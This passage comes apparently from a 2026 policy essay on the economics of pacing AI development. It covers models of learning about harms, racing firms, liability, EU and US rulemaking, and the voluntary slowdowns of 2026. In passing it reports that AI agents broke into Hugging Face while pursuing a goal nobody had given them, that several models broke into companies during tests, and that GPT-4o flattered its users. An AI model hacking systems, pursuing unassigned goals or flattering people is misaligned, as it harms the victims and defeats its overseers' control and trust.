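With these values of b, d and δ, society does best to adopt AI fully when the chance of harm is below 15 per cent, partially when it is between 15 and about 29 per cent, and not at all above that. Without learning, it would adopt fully below 25 per cent and not at all above. The prospect of learning therefore reduces adoption when the chance of harm is between 15 and 25 per cent, and increases it between 25 and about 29 per cent. Gans (2025), the version published in *Economic Policy*, concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption,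 especially when people can reverse it.

### If waiting is enough

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn as time passes, however much or little they use the technology. At the start there is some chance μ that a disaster lies ahead, meaning that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each year without a disaster is mildly good news, and the estimated chance falls according to

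dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

Each sector of the economy has to decide when to switch from an old technology to the new one. Write Q_O and Q_N for what the old and new technologies produce, g_O and g_N for how fast each improves, and ρ for the rate at which people discount the future. If disaster strikes, a sector already using the new technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back, and it then suffers damage equal to d times its output for good. Leaving out a factor for how well the technology suits each sector, a sector should switch when

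Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now. The right side is what it expects to lose by being trapped, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the damage the new one does beyond its own output. Dividing by ρ − g gives the present value of a stream that grows at rate g when people discount at rate ρ.

If the damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so rapid improvement makes a permanent mistake much worse. With ρ at 4 per cent, a dollar of yearly damage has a present cost of about $71 if it grows at 2.6 per cent, and $500 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

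Suppose a disaster in some sector would do damage equal to three times the old technology's output, and 40 years have passed without one. Whether the sector should switch then depends on how fast the new technology improves. At 2.6 per cent a year, switching gains 0.27 times the old technology's output and risks an expected loss of 0.19 times that output, so the sector should switch. At 3.8 per cent, the gain rises to 1.05 but the expected loss rises to 1.72, so the sector should keep waiting to adopt the new technology. Waiting also loses less than it seems to, because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future and a short delay hardly affects them.

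In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years at the slower growth rate and almost 60 at the faster one. These figures are not forecasts.

In the faster case, growth is just below the discount rate, so small changes in either number have large effects, and the formula fails if growth exceeds the discount rate. The surprising result also reverses when the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and advise interpreting it with caution.

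They make a stronger argument about markets. A firm weighs the same gain against only its own share of the damage, so it adopts AI too early. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would be among the first to adopt AI when it should be the last. A single tax on AI slows everyone but can't change that order, while a separate tax for each sector or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can.

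### How good the research has to be

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody does research. But a real pause teaches people little unless somebody uses it to do research, as Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* points out in summarising Gans's argument. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown in deciding how long to wait.

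Gans's framework shows how productive it would have to be. Suppose researchers who study an unreleased technology for one period have a probability L of finding the harm, if there is one. Waiting for their results, and adopting the technology only if they find nothing, is worth

δ[b − μd + μL(d − b)].

If people can undo the release of the technology with a 30 per cent chance of harm, adopting it at once is worth 0.43, and waiting is better only if L is above about 75 per cent. If they can't undo it, the alternative to waiting is never adopting it, and waiting is better once L passes 22 per cent. So laboratory research has to be very good to justify holding back a model that the developer can withdraw, but even mediocre research justifies delaying a permanent release.

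The break-even points depend on the damage, d. If d were 10 instead of 4, early release would no longer be worthwhile above a 17 per cent chance of harm, even with the option of withdrawal.

### Testing on a few people first

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend a middle course in which a developer can release a system to a limited group, see what happens, and then expand or withdraw it. They assume that the first testers teach more than later ones. If a group of a certain size is sure to reveal the harm, a fraction s of that group reveals it with probability s^α, where α is less than 1. With α at 0.5, testing on 1 per cent of the group gives a 10 per cent chance of revealing the harm, and testing on 25 per cent gives a 50 per cent chance. Under Gans's assumption, 1 per cent of users would give a 1 per cent chance.

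Which assumption is better depends on how common the fault is. If one user in a thousand runs into it, 10,000 testers will almost certainly expose it. If only one in a million does, they have about a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and doubling the number of testers roughly doubles that chance, as Gans assumes. Small trials therefore tend to find common faults but miss rare ones, however severe.

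Developers in this model are more optimistic than the rest of society, which is why taxes alone fail. Suppose releasing a system would bring $60 million in benefits, all of which the developer can collect from its customers. The regulator expects the system to do $100 million of harm to outsiders, but the developer expects $40 million. If the developer has to pay for whatever harm occurs, it still expects to come out ahead, so it releases the system. Liability would work if both sides agreed about the risk and the developer could afford the damages.

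The regulator could instead charge $100 million in advance, which would stop the release. But it also has to get the size of the test right. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it values a test more and wants to include more people than the regulator would. To correct for this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more, and developers would then pretend to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues note that advance taxes do work in Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), where developers' private beliefs don't cause this problem.

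Their solution is to limit the number of testers directly. The regulator either permits full release or sets a cap, then approves or withdraws the system after seeing the results. It doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer wants to test on at least as many people as the cap allows. A regulator with these powers is fully an approving body. More than 50 financial regulators already run similar schemes, known as sandboxes, in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers.

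The policy is optimal by the regulator's own estimate of the risk. If the developer's lower estimate is right, the policy enforces the regulator's mistake, although a good test should narrow their disagreement. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that both sides see the same test results, but AI developers mostly decide what outsiders see.

They treat permanent releases rather crudely, by giving the future no weight. The regulator then either allows a system or forbids it, since there is no later decision for a test to improve. Gans's approach is more useful here, because a permanent release to some people can still protect the others.

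Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They now point to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which is a fair but imperfect example because Anthropic also wanted to give defenders time to fix their software.

### A limit that rises with the evidence

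A regulator may not know what, if anything, a developer is learning. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for rules that work well whatever the developer learns privately. They identify "weak optimism" as a danger. Suppose a firm will keep developing a technology until it sees a 40 per cent chance of harm, while society would want to stop at 20 per cent. If the firm's estimate stays around 35 per cent, it will continue even though society would want it to stop.

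A constant tax on development may not prevent this, and in the worst case the losses are unbounded. A fixed limit prevents it. Below the limit, Koh and Sanguanmoo would not also tax each step of development, so the firm can respond freely to what it learns.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use with learning by waiting. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. Greater scale and more time both bring information, and they can interact, as when a side effect appears only after people have used something for years. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it bears only part of the harm or collects an outsized share of the gains.

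They find that the regulator should set a cap for each period and revise it as evidence comes in. To choose the cap, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology if it were in charge, using only its own information. It might allow a certain scale this year, for example, and twice as much next year if the results are good. If the results are bad, the cap stays the same. It never falls, because in this model nobody can reverse what the firm has already done. For AI models that companies can switch off, a regulator would also want the power to lower the cap.

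If the firm reaches the cap, society gets exactly what the regulator's own plan would have delivered. If the firm stops short, it has probably learned something discouraging or wants to keep its options open. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, a delay that suits the firm will also suit society. With the cap, the regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by running the technology itself, even if it never finds out why the firm slowed down.

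Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case. Other rules can match it, but the regulator would later have reason to abandon them, and firms might act on that expectation. The result also holds when waiting gives time to develop safeguards, as long as safeguards don't become easier to develop at larger scale.

The proof doesn't establish who should set the limit or how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave both questions to democratic debate. They also write that the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from it. That version of their paper is dated 2 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

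### Who has to be competent

The four main models put their trust in different people:

| Economic model | How people learn of harm | Who sets the pace | What the regulator has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gans | By use | One planner | The chance and size of the harm, and stopping when it appears |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Firms, subject to taxes or bans | The damage in each sector |
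| Guerreiro and colleagues | By use, in a limited test | One developer, subject to a cap and then approval | The expected harm, the size of the test and the meaning of its results |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By use and by waiting | One firm, subject to a rising cap | Its own best plan, revised as evidence arrives |

All four assume a regulator or planner who wants what is best for society and acts promptly on what it knows, which may not be true of real officials. In Gans's first example, where a release can be undone, releasing was right up to a 39 per cent chance of harm. The blame-averse official described earlier, who feels only a tenth of the benefit, would refuse anything above about 5 per cent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee has the same weakness, because it is only a guarantee of matching the regulator's own plan. If that plan is too cautious or poorly informed, a firm with good private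 evidence of safety still can't exceed the cap.

Firms err in the other direction, adopting too readily. In Gans's example, a firm that bears half the damage would adopt the technology even if the chance of harm were as high as 66 per cent. A firm that bears less than a quarter of the damage would keep selling even after the harm came to light, because its gains would still exceed its own losses. Learning by use then protects nobody unless customers, courts or a regulator can make the firm stop. Defenders of markets often find Gans's case for early release useful, but it relies on a planner who withdraws the technology if it proves harmful.

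Gans says he describes what a planner should aim for and leaves out how firms behave. He adds that countries can learn from each other's releases, which gives each a reason to let another go first. None of the four models includes firms racing one another, or the many small firms whose separate experiments Hayek's followers value.

### Which pitfalls fit which assumption

GPT-4o's flattery is close to the kind of fault that best supports Gans's argument for early release, because users noticed it and OpenAI could undo it. Many faults in chatbots that run on a company's own servers are probably similar. But OpenAI might have caught the flattery with less harm through a limited release if it had asked trial users whether the answers were honest, as well as whether they liked them.

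Schools are a harder case. Gans argues that laboratory tests can show the direct effects of an AI tool but not what happens once teachers and students have adapted to it. For instance, AI might at first discourage students by making assessment harder, and later help them with personal tuition. Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example of where a release may be impossible to reverse, even after it becomes clear that students are learning less. If both are right, some schools should adopt the tools well before others. The schools that wait would also provide a comparison, without which it would be hard to tell whether AI had caused any change. Much the same applies to jobs, where employers may not rehire the people they have let go.

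Some harms take both widespread use and many years to appear, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI. Rapid adoption would not reveal these harms much sooner, and a pause before release would not reveal them at all. Koh and Sanguanmoo's combination of use and time describes these harms best.

Researchers can study dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, before a model is released. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it is better to wait, provided that somebody does this research. A limit that applied only to release would not cover internal prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap can apply to development as well as use, so it could in principle cover such prototypes if the regulator could see what was happening inside the company.

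Learning by use is least suitable for catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone to start a pandemic, because the first clear signal might be the disaster itself. If the damage in Gans's example were 1,000 times the benefit, early release would not be worthwhile above a 0.2 per cent chance of harm, even if people could withdraw the system afterwards. Such estimates are unreliable, so the decision would depend on how well researchers can test for the danger without releasing the system.

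## Whether competition sets a safe pace

A firm that would like to go more slowly has to consider what its rivals will do. Suppose two equally capable firms compete for a prize worth 100, such as leadership of the market for advanced AI. At equal speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 80 per cent. Each firm that races also adds an independent 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. This table is an illustration with invented numbers. It shows what each firm can expect, with firm A first:

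| | Firm B goes slowly | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A goes slowly | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| Firm A races | 72, 18 | 40.5, 40.5 |

A expects more from racing whatever B does: 72 instead of 50 if B goes slowly, and 40.5 instead of 18 if B races. The same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and expect 40.5 each, although each would expect 50 if both went slowly.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, disputes that AI fits this pattern. Whether it does depends partly on the size of the danger. If each racing firm added a 50 per cent chance of disaster, racing against a slow rival would bring a firm only 40, so two cautious firms would stay cautious. But two firms already racing would continue, since each would expect 12.5 from racing and 10 from slowing down alone. Slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival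 did only if each racing firm added more than a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a fuller model. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities exceed that knowledge. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, they can sustain restraint but not constant racing.

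Competing firms can sometimes set a careful pace without a regulator, but only if they believe the danger is high and can see each other's progress. In this model they count only their own lost profits, so they will accept more danger than society would. A firm that can hide a new AI model until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes racing ahead more tempting. Developers do keep strong models to themselves, as the prototype in the Hugging Face attack showed. An embedded evaluator who could report on such models would make restraint easier to sustain.

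### How many firms, and with what resources

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice*, which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Teams can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that transparency helps, probably because firms in their model can respond to each other over time, while teams in the earlier model choose only once.

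*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Being first is enormously valuable, but an unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

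Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race to build AGI even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted in UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five racing firms create a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 100. A sixth firm expects to lose 40 if it stays out. If it joins, the risk rises to 42 per cent, but it gains a one-in-six chance of a prize worth 50 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then about 37, so it joins, even though it would be better off if no firm raced.

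The same threshold determines whether restricting resources such as computing power helps. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of them on safety. Rationing computing power would then slow the race but make its outcome more dangerous. When there are many firms, extra resources raise the risk, so rationing lowers it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of what Hayek's followers recommend.

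*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches a different conclusion about how the number of firms affects safety. In its model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a firm more likely to win, and the chance of disaster depends only on the firm with the loosest restrictions. If N firms start out equal, the gain from loosening slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two firms and 0.16 for five. The gain falls because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more rivals. Two firms are therefore the worst case, at least when firms value winning much less than survival.

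Both models imply that a single developer would be more careful than two. Their predictions differ on whether going from three frontier developers to five would make the market safer or more dangerous, so they are a weak basis for merger policy. Having only one developer would also leave nobody else with the deep access needed to catch its mistakes.

### What a common rule might change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much rivalry speeds up development. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a single binding rule designed for the companies' best joint result, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 per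 cent.

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would race that fast. If the danger at full speed were below about 12 per cent, no strength of rivalry would make them do so.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. In it, if only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit than it would from a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect competitors to slow down too if a company can convincingly commit to caution. Both results can hold if rivals do slow down, but only part of the way.

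Gan also finds that companies would stop racing if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could get ahead by hurrying. In practice, companies publish late and selectively, and open findings would also reach foreign competitors. Still, the result suggests that secrecy, as well as the number of firms, drives the race.

### What rewards caution

Competition can also reward firms for being careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards. He says he sometimes saw a similar effect with customers and the media.

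The mechanism is plausible, but this evidence comes from a company that benefits if people believe it, and Amodei gives no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits value. Amodei himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

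A firm that expects bad publicity has reason to prevent incidents, but also to keep quiet about them. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Customers who pay for reliability push firms to fix the faults that customers can see. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of complaints. But customers cannot slow the whole industry through what they buy. In a Pew survey from February 2026, cited in the LessWrong essay, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Someone in that majority who picks the most cautious company's chatbot still lives with the risks that its rivals create.

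Incidents ought to cost firms money, but evidence from 2026 suggests that the losses were bearable. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It might have raised more without the incidents, but they did not drive investors away.

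A market could also reward caution directly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day it announced that it would delay training its next model. But the rise is weak evidence for the race to the top, because the stock joined a set of global indexes the same day, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the stock whatever they thought of the delay. Anthropic had warned investors in its share filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

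Liability would make incidents more expensive for AI firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. It argues that well-designed private liability can deter them, even from releases that might kill everyone. Although no court could collect damages after extinction, the same loss of control that could cause it is more likely to cause a smaller disaster, for which the firm would have to pay. Fear of those damages therefore discourages releases that risk either outcome. The argument fails if a model causes no smaller disasters first, or if the firm thinks it will escape paying for them.

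### How a weak rule can lower safety

Even when customers pay for safety, firms may provide too little of it because several firms often contribute to one product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, such as for hospitals. In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

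Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, so it stops paying for safety. The specialist supplies all 0.49 and barely breaks even. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. With the same even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum.

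A stricter rule that covers both firms works much better. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Neither firm would do this without a rule, because each pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only half the revenue. But each would welcome a rule that forced the other to do its part.

The model assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer neglects. A hospital supplier can add warnings and checks, but it can hardly remove an AI system's tendency to deceive. When the specialist cannot fix a fault, a rule aimed only at the specialist might keep the product off the market instead of making it less safe. Either way, rules about faults that only the developer can fix are better aimed at the developer.

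### The voluntary slowdowns of 2026

AI companies sometimes accepted delays before 2026. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required it to weaken a model or postpone its release if the model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. That February, its safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that Amodei delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which showed that the model was less capable than feared. He called the decision "painful" because of pressure from competitors.

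Anthropic lost more by delaying Claude Mythos. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later said the company had held the model back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. If he is right, a single firm can hold back despite competition, but it loses ground to its rivals when it does.

In July more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, note that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter, and that Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". They also warn that slowing down could delay new cures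 and other large benefits.

In September, Amodei went further and gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about such failures. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

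On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Amodei said, so six weeks is a substantial concession.

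The effect on the pace of AI is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continued during the delay. Gan's model suggests that a company can also make up some of the lost ground later, because computing capacity keeps growing while it holds back. In that model, cutting the share of computing power spent on research from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens an 18-month period by only about four months.

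Outsiders could not check the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and that the share filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The delay was therefore not a new response to the public debate, though it was probably real, because false statements in such filings carry legal penalties. Meanwhile, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so any rewards for caution had not stopped the company from speeding up.

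### Why rivals cannot simply agree

If one company achieves little by slowing down alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay products can also keep prices high and avoid spending on innovation. It can be hard for outsiders to distinguish an agreement meant to prevent a disaster from a cartel.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of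 Commerce asked antitrust experts about such exemptions in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The lawsuit shows a problem with relying on competition for a safe pace. The law requires firms to decide separately, and in the race models, firms that decide separately often go too fast. A government can impose a limit that the firms could not lawfully agree on among themselves. A governance body with authority over pace therefore has an advantage over any voluntary arrangement, provided the government wants to use that authority.

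Trump called the campaign to slow down a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. On 29 September he and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still reduce the danger in other ways.

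Well before the accord, Sacks had suspected the motives of companies that ask for rules. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Stigler's theory makes that a reasonable suspicion. But the race models suggest that a firm may instead want rules so that it can slow down without losing to its rivals. One way to tell the motives apart is to look at whom a proposed rule would burden. A firm seeking protection would favour costs that small competitors can't afford, while a firm seeking relief from the race would accept a limit that binds the leaders, itself included.

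### If China does not slow down

A national governance body can slow only the firms under its authority. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he thinks that if American companies held back while Chinese ones continued, the United States would lose its lead and the world would face the same dangers from developers it trusted less.

The objection assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that if American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less capable models to learn from and fewer good ideas to steal. One common way to learn from a better model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the better model's answers.

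ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects estimates of how much this matters. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation.

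As a rough calculation, suppose American companies work at half speed for a year, losing six months of progress, while Chinese companies' own research continues as before. If Chinese progress were independent of American work, an American lead of 6.5 months would shrink to half a month. But if copying closes half of the gap that would otherwise exist, a 6.5-month lead implies a gap of 13 months without copying. The slowdown reduces that gap to seven months, and copying halves it to a lead of 3.5 months. Slowing down still shrinks the American lead, but by much less than the objection suggests.

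The effect of a slowdown also depends on how a government imposes it. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or research methods to reduce the American lead. Longer delays before public release would probably preserve it, because Chinese developers would have to wait for new models to copy. But such delays would not slow development inside the American companies, where several of the dangers of 2026 arose.

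The estimates are uncertain, and the dependence may be weakening. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. If such defences hold, American companies would start with a larger lead, but each month of delay would then shorten it by nearly a full month.

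## How quickly governments and firms respond

Slowing AI down, or making a developer repair a model, helps only if it happens in time. Comparing how quickly a firm withdrew one product with how quickly a legislature wrote rules for a continent is a poor way to judge which can act in time, because the jobs are so different. Defenders of markets tend to rely on this comparison when they argue, as they often do, that law moves too slowly.

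To respond to a pitfall, a government or firm must notice it, decide what to do, enforce the decision, and revise the decision if it turns out to be wrong. General laws, agency rules, emergency orders and firms' own repairs are delayed at different steps.

### Writing a general law

The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of a slow law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, in a draft with no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. They added duties for developers of general-purpose models before agreeing on a final version in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations have been taking effect in stages since then, according to the law firm Cooley.

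Many of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that firms would use to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, describes the resulting amendments as the first formal set made to the Act and a response to acknowledged problems in implementing it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers signed the amendments on 8 July 2026 and the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

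| Obligation | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
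| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most other transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to the law firm Cobalt. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises developers of general-purpose models. National Law Review therefore warns companies not to read the amendment as a broad pause.

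The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will take effect six years and seven months after the Act was proposed. Lawmakers took about half of that time to agree on the text and put it into force. The other half is for preparing enforcement, and includes 16 months added by the postponement. People whom a faulty hiring system rejects in early 2027 will not have a protection that lawmakers agreed on in 2023.

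The same lawmakers can move faster on a narrower question. The amendment entered into force about eight months after it was proposed. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, describes its new bans, which applied less than five months after signature. They probably applied so soon in part because a ban on one kind of product needs fewer technical standards than a set of duties for thousands of products.

### Issuing an agency rule

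An agency rule fills in the details of an existing law. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposal, considers public comments and issues a final rule. Estimates of how long this takes differ widely, mainly because researchers measure from different starting points and include different rules.

Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports on a study by Public Citizen, a consumer group that generally favours regulation. The study found that rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years from the day an agency first listed them in its public agenda. The Environmental Protection Agency took almost four years. The process was also slowing, and rules completed in 2016 had taken 3.8 years on average, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*.

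An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, gives figures more favourable to the agencies. Among the roughly 360 rulemakings it covers, the median time from the first formal notice was 401 days, or about 13 months, and 46 per cent took less than a year. The slow cases came from particular agencies. The air-pollution office of the Environmental Protection Agency typically needed two and a half years for a significant rule, while the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, needed just over one year.

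Neither count includes the time before an agency starts work. *Aviation Rulemaking*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 76 significant Federal Aviation Administration rules from 1995 to 2000. Once the agency had formally begun a rule, it took a median of two and a half years to finish. But for a quarter of the rules that Congress had ordered, and a third of those that accident investigators had recommended, at least five years passed before the agency began. In those cases the agency had already been told of the problem, and the longest delay came before it started the rule.

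Agencies can move faster when they find "good cause" to skip the advance proposal and issue an interim final rule at once, but they give up much of the chance to catch mistakes beforehand. Legis1, a legislative news service, says in its summary of a 2026 GAO report that agencies now invite comments on 99 per cent of these rules after issuing them. It adds that late comments have limited influence on a rule's core provisions.

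### Using a power that already exists

The fastest government actions on AI in 2026 involved no new law. On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking skill, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of hacking skill. The order stated that it did not authorise any licensing requirement.

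The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. METR says one of its standard capability tests typically takes at least one to two weeks, so 14 days would have left little time to act on the results.

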